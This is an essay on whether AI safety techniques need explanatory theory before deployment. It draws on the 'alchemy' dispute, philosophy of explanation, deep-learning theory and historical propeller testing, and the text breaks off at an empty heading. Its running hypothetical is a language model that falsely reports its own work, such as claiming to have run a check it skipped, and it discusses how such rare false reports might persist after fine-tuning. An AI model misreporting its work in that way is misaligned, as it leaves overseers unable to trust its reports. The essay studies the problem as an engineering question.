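# Theory, Heuristics and Validation in AI Safety Engineering

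## The question and where it came from

AI safety engineering is the work of making AI systems less likely to do harm. Its practitioners found most of their methods by trial and error. Someone tried a new way of training or supervising a model, the model behaved better in tests, and others adopted the method. Few of these methods have an accepted explanation of why they work. Whether developers should have such an explanation before releasing a system is a version of an old question about engineering, and companies that build large language models now face it in practice.

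### Models, techniques and deployment

A large language model is a neural network, that is, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have trillions of them. In the first stage of training, which engineers call pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a guess at the next token, a word or a piece of one. A formula called the loss scores how bad the guess was, and the training program then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic step as

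θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the parameters together, t is the step number, and L is the loss. ∇L is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down what the model should know or how it should arrive at an answer.

A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of material chosen for the purpose. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes two common forms. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to follow requests, usually from examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback strengthens the behaviour that human evaluators prefer. Both still adjust the model's parameters in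 small steps, but towards a different goal from that of pre-training.

A safety technique is a method applied to an AI system in training, testing or use to reduce harmful behaviour. Examples include fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests and a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Developers seldom rely on a single technique. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they combine safeguards in training, deployment and subsequent monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

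Deployment is the step from testing a model to using it. Customers, or the developer's own staff, give the model real work, and its mistakes have consequences. The developer picks the tasks in a test, but other people pick them after deployment, and some will try to get around the safeguards.

Validating a technique means showing with evidence that it does what its makers claim under the stated conditions of use, which is different from understanding it. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, separates "operational rigor", the testing and monitoring that make a system perform reliably, from "epistemic rigor", the proofs, predictions and controlled experiments that build scientific knowledge. Aeronautical engineers have both, since they test aircraft whose behaviour is already constrained by good theory. Doctors often get reliable results from treatments they only partly understand. According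 to Nguyen, AI developers are in a weaker position than either, because they often lack a theory that limits how their systems behave or predicts how they fail, so they have to rely on testing instead of understanding.

Experiments can explain why a technique works without proving a theorem, though a demand for a "theory" of the technique is easily heard as a demand for theorems. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists three separate goals among those that researchers in the field may have: characterising in theory what a machine can learn, gaining understanding from careful experiments, and building a system that predicts accurately.

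### That it works, why it works, where it stops

People who call a safety technique "proven" may mean that it works, that they know why it works, or that they know where it stops working. Each claim needs different evidence, and there can be plenty for one and almost none for another.

One example is scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers have checked these formulas across many orders of magnitude, so they know that the pattern holds and a fair amount about how far, but they do not agree on why. Simon and colleagues note that no current framework can robustly predict the exponents in these formulas from first principles in realistic settings.

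Nguyen recounts a well-known finding that points the other way. Image classifiers were much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than a cow on a beach. Photographs of cows usually include grass, so a test on ordinary photographs would support the claim that the classifiers work and would miss the failure on beaches. Someone who knew that the classifiers relied on the background could have guessed where they would fail, but someone who didn't know this could also have found the failure by trying enough unusual pictures. Knowing why a method works is therefore one way to find out where it fails. Much of the disagreement over safety techniques is about whether any other way is reliable enough to stake people's safety on.

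Suppose a developer has a language model that carries out tasks and then reports on what it did. The developer applies a new fine-tuning method and tests the model on 10,000 tasks. In these tests, the model never makes a false report about its own work, such as claiming to have run a check that it skipped. Nobody knows why the method has this effect. The developer has to decide whether to deploy the model.

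The 10,000 tasks are evidence that the method works, at least on tasks like those. The developer has no explanation of why it works, and knows about where it stops working only that no failure turned up in the test. The method might fail on much longer tasks, in a different model, or with users who push for good news, and the test gives no evidence about these cases unless the 10,000 tasks included them.

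### The alchemy dispute

The argument over methods that work for unknown reasons became public in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting a "test of time" award for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht, and he said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. In *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, an article in *Science*, Hutson (2018) summarised the charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. François Chollet, also at Google, spoke in the same article of "folklore and magic spells".

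One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a widely used procedure that rescales the signals inside a network during training. He held that nobody understood it. A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) admitted in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence praising how well it works in practice. With that sentence restored, batch normalisation closely resembles the invented fine-tuning method.

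Another example held up less well. The talk had described three cases of gradient descent behaving unstably, and in one of them a change in how the software rounded numbers had wrecked the training. A colleague found that the new rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, an invalid value that made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. Close investigation of that one failure had explained what looked like a mystery of deep learning. They stood by the other two cases, in which merely changing the order in which the computer added numbers could send training to a drastically different result.

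Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook and had spent much of his career on neural networks, answered within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more important to him, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is good too and that in the history of technology the invention has "almost always preceded" the theory. He said the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and he also cited radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists drift towards simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance.

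LeCun also thought the alchemy charge was dangerous, citing the history of his own field. Neural networks had worked well in many situations, but no one could guarantee that their training would converge on a solution. He wrote that the machine learning community abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods it could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

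The second argument seems stronger because it concerns the technology in dispute and identifies a drawback of preferring methods that come with proofs. The list of inventions is weaker evidence, since other people can list cases where the theory came first. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, cite Einstein's equation for mass and energy, which preceded the first atomic bomb by forty years, and the universal approximation theorem of 1989, which preceded ChatGPT by about 33. The second example is less convincing, because the theorem guarantees that any continuous function can be approximated by some neural network, but not that training will find that network. The order of theory and invention evidently varies. None of the examples on either side includes a count of the accidents people tolerated while the theory was missing, which is what a safety engineer would most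 like to know.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. He blamed the trouble on teaching, because newcomers see entire models working but never the small building blocks, so the craft looks like magic to them. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let skilled practitioners pass on what they know. Rahimi and Recht used "rigour" chiefly to mean better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, rather than more mathematics. They complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, and wrote that "because it worked" is a justification of last resort.

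They also wrote that they were not asking the field to slow down, and neither side proposed holding a method back until somebody had explained it. The two sides were arguing about how researchers should spend their time and what should count as a good reason for a claim. The addendum mentioned safety only as a neighbouring area of work that the two men considered equally important.

People kept using the word "alchemy" anyway. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a panel called *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?*, with LeCun among the speakers. Years later, he was still objecting to people who dismiss "bona fide engineering and empirical science" as alchemy, according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*. The comparison most relevant to safety came from a 2018 blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, whose author teaches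 cryptography and often likens the subject before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy. Unlike a steam engine, a cipher has to withstand people who are trying to break it, and so do many safeguards on a language model.

### The state of theory in 2026

More than eight years after Rahimi's talk, theorists were describing the field in much the same terms. Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors call current knowledge of deep learning "primitive", even though their 2026 paper argues that a scientific theory is on its way, which gave them reason to present that knowledge favourably. They also write that the handling of large models "remains more alchemy than science". Engineers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and theory has little part in daily practice. In a January 2026 survey of research on the theory of language models, Gan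 and colleagues likewise concluded that engineers have to treat these models largely as black boxes.

Large neural networks are hard to explain because they have so many interacting parts, even though a developer can record every parameter and every step of the training. Gan and colleagues add that large models show behaviour that does not appear in smaller ones, which weakens any explanation worked out on a small, tractable example. Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy but not medicine, which also relies on incomplete explanations. Part of his answer is that researchers in mature sciences usually know at what level to look, such as the cell for one question and the molecule for another. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, the training data, the optimisation procedure or some mixture. Anyone trying to explain the 10,000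 clean reports would face this difficulty from the start.

Theory has had some practical successes. Engineers can now choose a learning rate by experimenting on small models and use it on large ones, and mathematics supports the transfer. *Quick paper review*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author gathered from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this sort had not been useful in practice for large language models. The essay accepts the learning-rate result as an exception but adds that engineers can find the same rules by experiment or with simple toy models. This evidence is informal, but it is consistent with what the theorists concede.

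A developer who gives up on explanation also cannot fall back on a well-established practice of validation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update found that safeguards vary in effectiveness from one deployment context to another, and that the field has few shared measures of how well they perform in the real world over time. A technique that works well in one setting may therefore not work well in another.

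When applied to safety, the 2017 dispute between Rahimi and LeCun also raises the question of what a developer may release, which neither of them was asking. Nguyen thinks AI may well become more general through performance testing alone, but that understanding is indispensable for keeping highly capable systems safe. Others think a good record is enough, as they do for many things they use every day.

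Judging between them requires answering three questions. The first is what the two kinds of knowledge are. Explanatory knowledge is an account of why something happens that also covers what would happen under different conditions. A codified heuristic is a written rule for action that people rely on because it has worked, whether or not anyone knows why. The second question is what evidence each needs before anyone should trust it. The third, which the developer with 10,000 clean reports has to answer, is whether somebody must explain the method before the model goes into use.

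## What makes knowledge explanatory

A developer who says that a fine-tuning method works "because it trains the model to check its reports" is offering an explanation, which may be true, false or empty. Philosophers of science have worked since the 1940s on what an explanation must contain, and some of their answers would be more useful to the developer than others.

### Accounts of explanation

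The modern discussion of explanation began with the deductive-nomological model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the model's most influential statement. In this model, we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the conditions at the time. For example, we can explain why a water pipe burst overnight by deducing it from the law that water expands as it freezes, the temperature that night, and the strength of the pipe.

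Deducing a fact is not enough to explain it. You can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills. People who take them regularly do not become pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills are not the reason. Hempel's model also requires laws, which are scarce in biology and economics and probably scarcer in deep learning.

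Other philosophers therefore look for a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a mechanism as a set of organised parts that work together to produce an effect. A biologist explains a nerve impulse by describing the cell membrane, its channels, the charged particles on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. On this view, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery while leaving its mechanism unknown.

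Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Some want as much relevant detail as possible, but detail can make an explanation less useful. Each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some lung cancers, whereas smoking accounts for most of them, so doctors who want to prevent the disease target smoking. Similarly, a complete record of a neural network's parameters explains very little, even though it includes every detail.

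The philosopher James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposed a different test. With a good explanation, someone can work out what would have happened if things had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. A physicist derives the strength of the field from Coulomb's law, the basic law of electric force, by adding up the contributions of tiny segments of wire:

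E = q/(2πε₀r)

Here q is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Hempel would have accepted this derivation. Woodward points out that it also gives the field for twice the charge or half the distance, and that the same method gives the field for a wire bent into a circle. The physicist knows that the field depends on the wire's charge and shape and on the distance from it, but not on whether the wire is copper or iron.

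The changes relevant to explanation are interventions. An intervention on a suspected cause changes that cause, affects the outcome only through it, and is not correlated with anything else that affects the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, but turning the barometer's needle would not stop the storm. A randomised experiment is the standard example. Retraining a model with a new method and twice as much data is not an intervention on the method, because the extra data might be responsible for any improvement.

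Woodward requires an explanatory relation to stay the same under at least some interventions, a property he calls invariance, but he does not require it to be a law. A spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, until the spring breaks. Hooke's law is therefore invariant over a limited range, and it explains the spring's pull within that range. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime.

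Some explanations also go deeper than others. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation also lets a physicist work out how the fall would change at a great height or on a heavier planet. Applying to more cases does not by itself make an explanation deeper. A statement that combines Galileo's law with Boyle's law covers more cases, but it gives no new information about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

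### Why the engineer needs Woodward's test

Engineers need to predict what will happen when they make a model larger, give it longer tasks or sell it to customers who behave differently from the testers. An account that only shows why the old result was to be expected does not help them do so.

There are two possible explanations for the 10,000 clean reports. The fine-tuning may have strengthened a process in which the model compares its report with a log of its actions, or it may only have made the reports shorter, so that they contain fewer claims that could be false. Both explanations fit all 10,000 results, but they lead to different predictions. Deleting the log should bring false reports back if the comparison is responsible, but should have no effect if brevity is. If brevity is responsible, a customer who asks for long, detailed reports should also receive more false claims.

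The developer can run both experiments. If the model starts to report falsely when the log is missing, the developer has learned something about why the method works and where it stops working. The developer still does not know how the comparison happens inside the network, and a mechanist would call the explanation a sketch. But the explanation may be enough to decide which customers can safely have the model.

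Woodward acknowledges that his account is limited because it defines an intervention in causal terms, so testing one causal claim means assuming others. In the log experiment, the developer has to assume that deleting the log did not also make the tasks harder. Engineers routinely face this problem when they design experiments.

Explanatory knowledge, in this sense, is also what supports the rules that Mario Bunge called grounded, whose effectiveness known laws account for.

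### What passes for explanation

People easily mistake an accurate regularity for an explanation because they usually judge both by their predictions. A barometer predicts storms well but doesn't explain them. Observing more storms would never reveal this. Someone has to change the barometer's reading and see that doing so doesn't affect the weather.

A mathematical proof about an idealised network can be correct without explaining a real one. Simon and colleagues describe a well-studied case in which theorists make a network infinitely wide. With one way of scaling the starting parameters, each parameter then moves so little that theorists can solve the mathematics of training exactly. But unlike real networks, a network scaled this way never develops new internal features, and the theory often overestimates how much data learning requires.

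Some proofs explain why things happen in the world. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its bridges exactly once, given how the bridges connected the parts of the city. His proof explains why every attempt failed, because the real bridges were connected in the way he assumed. Similarly, a theorem about neural networks can explain a real system's behavior only if the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which has to be checked separately from the proof.

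A plausible story told afterwards may be neither as accurate as a regularity nor as certain as a proof. In one popular story, networks perform better on new data when training ends in a "flat" solution, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and the flatness is supposed to be the cause. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher's mostly sympathetic response to Simon and his co-authors, doubts this. It guesses that flatness is a proxy for some more fundamental property of the solution, in which case flatness would predict performance without causing it. An explanation also has to rule out some results that could have occurred, which this story doesn't seem to do. If flat solutions had performed worse, someone could have said that they were too crude to capture fine detail.

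### Scaling laws, a hard case

Scaling laws are difficult to classify. Within a family of network designs they are power laws, which means that the loss is proportional to a fixed power of the quantity that grows. For a model of size N, the simplest form is

L(N) = A·N^(−α)

Researchers fit A and α to measurements. If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 79 per cent of the smaller model's loss, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79.

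Unlike a barometer reading, the formula explains a little by Woodward's test, because a developer who trains a larger model does get a lower loss, by the amount the formula gives. It shows that the loss depends on size, data and computing power, and how strongly it depends on each. But the developer cannot use it to predict what would happen with a different kind of training text or a new design without training more models and fitting the numbers again.

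Researchers have proposed several causes for the exponent. It may come from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, from the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or from power laws already present in the tasks. It may also depend on the network's design and the training algorithm. Each proposal aims to produce a power law, so observing one does not show which proposal is right. Simon and colleagues say that predicting the exponent before training would be a decisive test. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* gives a good reason for this: the exponent is a single number that depends on everything about the data, the design and the training, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably have the right concepts.

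Scaling laws seem to be roughly where the study of falling bodies was before Newton, with regularities that have been measured but not explained. Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began this way, so the lack of an explanation doesn't discredit them. Scaling laws may be all a developer needs to plan a training budget, but they offer much less guidance on moving to an untried kind of data.

### The stability limit, worked through

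The stability limit in training is a better example of a phenomenon that researchers have largely explained. The starting point is a theorem about an idealised system. Take a model with one parameter θ, whose loss is a quadratic curve with its lowest point at zero:

L(θ) = ½hθ²

The number h is the curvature, which is large when the sides of the curve are steep. The slope at θ is hθ, so a training step with learning rate η gives

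θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηhθ(t) = (1 − ηh)θ(t)

Every step multiplies the parameter by the same factor. After t steps,

θ(t) = (1 − ηh)^t θ(0)

The parameter approaches zero only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1. Since η and h are both positive, the factor is always below 1. It stays above −1 only if ηh is less than 2, which means that

h < 2/η

For a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. With a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the lowest point and lands half as far away on the other side. At exactly 200, the factor is −1 and the parameter jumps back and forth forever. At 210, the factor is −1.1, so each jump is 10 per cent longer than the last, and after 100 steps the parameter is nearly 14,000 times as far from the lowest point as it was at the start.

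A model with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and on a quadratic loss it alone determines whether training is stable.

Real networks do not behave as this calculation suggests. In 2021, Cohen and co-workers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss could rise from one step to the next but kept falling over the long run. When they changed the learning rate, the plateau moved to the new value of 2/η. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues reproduce the results.

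On a quadratic loss, a sharpness that stayed above the limit would have wrecked the training. The theorem was correct, but the loss of a real network is not quadratic. A toy example with two parameters, x and s, shows how this can make the difference:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − cs

The parameter s is now the curvature in the direction of x. The small positive constant c gives s a steady upward push, as a stand-in for the rise in sharpness that the experimenters saw. The training steps are

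x(t+1) = (1 − ηs)x(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + η(c − ½x(t)²)

While x is close to zero, the curvature s rises. Once s passes 2/η, x swings from side to side in growing jumps, as in the quadratic case. But when the swings are large enough that x² exceeds 2c, the second equation makes s fall. When s drops below 2/η, the swings die down and s starts to rise again.

The term sx² is third order because it multiplies s by x twice, and a quadratic loss has no such term. In 2022, Damian and co-workers gave a general account in which the third derivatives of the loss link the swings to movement towards flatter regions. Later work separated training at the edge into a smooth average path and oscillations around it. According to Simon and colleagues, this work's quantitative predictions closely match experiments.

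This explanation passes Woodward's test because it predicts the effects of interventions. If the learning rate is halved to 0.005, the sharpness should settle near 400. If the third-order link is removed, training should diverge. Someone who knew only the 2021 regularity could have made the first prediction but not the second.

The explanation is incomplete. The toy example assumes the upward push. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, a simplified kind, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks. The theory is also most complete for training that uses all the data at every step. Developers train large language models on small batches, with algorithms that adapt the step size, and researchers have not yet fully extended the theory to such methods.

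### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues see results like this as parts of a coming theory, which they call learning mechanics after the branches of physics. They collect five bodies of work. Some researchers solve simplified networks exactly and have found, for instance, that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Others study limits such as infinite width. A third group looks for simple empirical laws, including scaling laws and the edge of stability. A fourth separates the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and this work led to a way of transferring learning rates to larger models. The fifth looks for behaviour that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

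Some of this work supplies the kind of knowledge Woodward asks for. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to imitate another and switched it between two ways of learning by intervening only on a number that multiplied its output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the parameters hardly moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the parameters grew and lined up with the features of the imitated network.

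Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately, which Simon and colleagues prefer to proving limits on the worst case. Older theories of learning concentrated on such guarantees. These worked well for simple models, but neural networks perform better than the guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues also want to specify where their theory stops applying, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

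Some researchers who argue for a theory of neural networks have responded to the objection that decades of work have produced none. They reply that large neural networks are recent, that there is far more to measure now, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but think "local theories" of its parts can be useful sooner. They tell critics who want a theory of the data instead that the field needs both. They compare their own work to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Even if AI systems work out the theory before people do, these researchers think the people who have to oversee those systems will need one they can follow.

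*Quick paper review* finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a useful theory. Its main complaint is that researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena they already knew about. This is true of the edge of stability, which was observed before it was explained, but the objection is not serious there because the explanation makes numerical predictions that could have turned out wrong. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. The essay notes that learning mechanics does not try to discover what algorithm a particular network has learned, or to provide a tool for auditing one. Its author later became slightly more positive about the work on very wide networks.

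A commenter on the essay concluded instead that the important structure may be in the data, because sophisticated theory of training is so hard to connect with frontier models. The essay's author replied by asking why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist, in the data or anywhere else. Neither had evidence that would settle the question. The success with learning rates does at least show that some facts about large models are simple enough to explain.

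### Averages and rare failures

People responsible for safety usually worry about rare events. Suppose a model reports falsely on one task in 100,000. Its reports are 99.999 per cent accurate, and a theory that predicted average accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point could not distinguish this model from a perfect one. Yet if customers give it a million tasks a day, it will make about ten false reports daily. The loss is even less sensitive to false reports, because it averages over every token and a false claim may take up only a few.

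An average also depends on which inputs it includes. A theory might correctly predict how a model behaves on typical requests, but someone trying to get around a safeguard searches for atypical ones.

A comment on *Quick paper review* makes a comparison with physics. Almost any large collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, whatever the details, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend sensitively on the particular piece. So an engineer who knows the properties of typical steel may still have to inspect a particular beam for cracks.

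Nobody knows whether false reporting depends on general features of the training method or on accidents of one training run. If it depends on general features, average-case theory could eventually predict how often it happens and what conditions make it more common. If it depends on accidents, two models trained in the same way could have the same loss and very different rates of false reports. The developer would then need an explanation of the individual model, which is outside the scope of learning mechanics.

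## What makes knowledge a codified heuristic

People built houses, bridges and pyramids long before anyone could explain why they stayed up. Builders followed rules that had worked before, and engineers still do wherever science doesn't provide an answer. Writers on engineering disagree about whether such a rule is justified by its past success alone or needs support from a scientific law.

### Koen and the state of the art

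Billy Vaughn Koen, an American engineer, thought that engineers never have anything firmer than heuristics. *Engineering Method*, an encyclopedia article that draws on his 2003 book *Discussion of the Method*, defines a heuristic as anything that plausibly helps with a problem but cannot ultimately be justified and may fail. "Allocate resources to the weak link" is a heuristic, and so are the equations and graphs that engineers use. A codified heuristic is narrower because it must be a written rule with a record of working.

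For Koen, engineering is the use of heuristics "to cause the best change in a poorly understood situation" with the resources at hand. By "best" he means the most desirable trade-off, for example between weight and cost. "Poorly understood" matters more here, because it means that engineers normally work without an explanation. They still lack a precise science for many decisions, and the science they do have does not always suit the task.

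According to Koen, engineers can make thousands of design decisions every day using fallible rules, with very few failures, because they usually modify designs that already work. This seems right for a bridge slightly longer than the last one. It is less reassuring about the fine-tuning method that produced 10,000 clean reports, because the method is new and the developer has no long-trusted version to modify.

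Koen's "state of the art" is the set of heuristics that suit a particular project at a particular date. An engineer who designed a CD player in 1985 had a different set from one who designed a CD player in 2000. Under Koen's rule of engineering, engineers should choose, at each decision, the heuristics they believe represent best practice at that moment. His Rule of Judgment is that everyone else should assess engineers against the best practice of that date, regardless of what later happened to the product, so an engineer can design something that fails without having done anything wrong.

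These rules are sensible for judging people, but they do not show whether a product is safe. A developer could follow the best practice of the day exactly and still release a harmful model because that practice was poor.

### Bunge and the law behind the rule

Mario Bunge, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, wrote in *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* (1999) that every technological rule is based on some scientific law, whereas the rules of thumb in arts and crafts are not. He added that any law with a practical use supports two rules, one for attaining an effect and one for avoiding it.

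A standard example is that iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. Someone who wants to demagnetise an iron bar should therefore heat it above that temperature, and someone who wants to keep it magnetised should not. A blacksmith who had merely noticed that a hot fire ruins magnets would know roughly the same two things about iron. But his experience with iron would give him no reason to expect that cobalt keeps its magnetism up to about 1,100 °C. Even the rule for keeping a bar magnetised covers only one thing to avoid, since hard knocks can also weaken a magnet.

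Bunge's own example is less convincing. He takes it as a law of sociology that the crime rate is a linear function of the unemployment rate, and derives the rule that a government should create jobs to reduce crime. A regularity can support a rule for action only if it continues to hold when somebody acts on it, which is Woodward's requirement of invariance under intervention. Bunge's law might not meet this requirement. If a drug epidemic raised both crime and unemployment, a straight line might fit the figures perfectly even though creating jobs would do nothing about crime.

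The developer of the fine-tuning method lacks a rule for avoiding an effect. The developer knows that applying the method produces clean reports, but not what would undo the effect. If the comparison with the log is responsible, nobody should run the model without a log, and if brevity is responsible, nobody should ask for long reports. The 10,000 results give no reason to choose one prohibition over the other.

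Bunge (1966) also doubted that success could prove a theory, and referred in *Technology as Applied Science* to "the alleged validating power of action". Sailors, for example, can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. This method works very well, even though no such sphere exists. A developer who justifies a rule with a theory therefore still has to test the theory separately, because the rule could work even if the theory were false.

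Bunge's claim that every technological rule rests on a law makes more sense as a standard for judging rules than as a description of engineering. It is too strong as a description, because his own list of technologies includes artificial intelligence, where engineers found many of their rules by trial and error. Under this standard, a rule is grounded only if it rests on a law, and is otherwise a rule of thumb, however well it has worked.

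### The propeller tests

Aircraft designers in the First World War needed propellers that suited their engines and airframes, but no theory was yet good enough to design one. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), William Durand and Everett Lesley, two engineers at Stanford University, tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel on campus between 1916 and 1926, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue of data for many years. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, later used the tests as a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

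Propeller theory treated each blade as a row of short wings, so a designer could in principle look up the force on each piece and add the forces. But a piece of propeller blade does not meet the air as a wing in a wind tunnel does, so the designer had to correct for the angle of attack, the blade's proportions, the speed and the interference between parts. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* describes these corrections as "far from satisfactory" because they rested on experimental data or on uncertain assumptions. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) explains that research engineers combine experiment and theory, as the propeller comparison did, to find out how well a theory will serve designers.

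Durand and Lesley did not wait for a better theory. They changed the features of a propeller systematically and measured what happened, a method that Vincenti called parameter variation. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first series, in 1917. The models were three feet across, and the two men varied five features:

- the pitch ratio, which is the distance the propeller would advance in one turn through a solid, divided by its diameter (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9)
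- the distribution of pitch along the blade (uniform or variable)
- the average width of the blade (15 or 20 per cent of the propeller's radius)
- the outline of the blade (nearly straight or curved and tapering)
- the driving face of the blade (flat or cambered)

Durand and Lesley tested all 48 combinations of three pitch ratios and two choices for each of the other four features (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). They drove each propeller at a range of speeds in a wind of about 30 or 40 miles an hour and measured its thrust and the torque needed to turn it. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* (Durand and Lesley, 1919) reports a later series that added 16 models with other forms, sections or pitch ratios.

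They also checked whether the tunnel was distorting the results. Its air stream was five and a half feet wide, and they worried that the edges might disturb a three-foot propeller. When they narrowed the stream to four feet, thrust and torque rose by 6 to 7 per cent. At five feet the readings were practically the same as at five and a half, so they concluded that the full stream was wide enough.

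### From the model to the aeroplane

No aircraft flew with a three-foot propeller. To make the measurements useful, Durand needed a rule for converting them to full size, and he took it from the theory of dimensions. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. Thrust can therefore depend on size, speed and the properties of the air only in certain combinations, even if nobody knows the exact form of the dependence. In modern notation his result is

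T = ρD²V² · f(V/ND, μ/ρDV, V/U, …)

T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air, D the diameter of the propeller, V the speed of the aircraft, N the number of turns per second, μ the viscosity of the air and U the speed of sound. The dots stand for two more ratios that cover the stiffness and density of the blade. The function f is unknown, but if all the ratios in the brackets are the same for a model and a full-size propeller of the same shape, f has the same value for both, so a test of the model is enough to find that value.

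The ratios cannot all be the same. For a three-foot model of a nine-foot propeller on an aircraft that flies at 90 miles an hour, matching the viscosity ratio in the same air requires a wind of 270 miles an hour, three times the aircraft's speed and far more than Durand's tunnel could produce. Matching the ratio for the speed of sound requires a wind of 90 miles an hour. Durand saw that only a full-size model would meet every condition.

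He therefore left some conditions out. He ignored viscosity because the air around a propeller is so turbulent, and experiments indicated that the compression of the air and the bending of the blades usually had small effects. What remains is

T = ρD²V² · f(V/ND)

Suppose the nine-foot propeller turns 20 times a second at 90 miles an hour, which is 132 feet per second. V/ND is then 132/(20 × 9), or about 0.73. In a 40-mile-an-hour wind, the model has the same ratio if it turns about 26.7 times a second. The full-size propeller is three times as wide and moves through the air 2.25 times as fast, so its thrust should be 3² × 2.25², or about 46, times that of the model. If the model pulls with 8 pounds, the full-size one should pull with about 365.

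Durand and Lesley tested part of this rule in the tunnel with four propellers of the same shape, between 30 and 48 inches across. After scaling, the results were substantially the same, though those for the 36-inch propeller were slightly high, which Durand attributed to a small error in its shape. But tests over this range provide little evidence about a nine-foot propeller. Durand wrote that reasoning alone could not justify leaving out the other conditions, and that the rule's authority had to come from experience with full-size propellers.

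That experience came in 1924, when Lesley took charge of flight tests of five full-size propellers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926), he and Durand compared the results with wind-tunnel tests of similar models. Efficiency in flight was close to what the models had shown, but thrust and power were about 6 to 10 per cent higher than expected. The simplified rule had worked fairly well, and designers could now allow for its error.

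Neither Koen nor Bunge seems to describe this case fully. The theory of dimensions grounds the way thrust scales with size and speed, but no law accounted for the measured values of f. Bunge's division would split the designer's knowledge in half, while Koen would call all of it heuristic and lose that distinction. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* records Vincenti's view that a project such as the Britannia Bridge, a nineteenth-century iron bridge in Wales, produced engineering knowledge, which he thought quite different from scientific knowledge. The propellers fit that description, provided that engineering knowledge can include some borrowed theory, without which the catalogue would have applied only to three-foot propellers.

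### What codification adds

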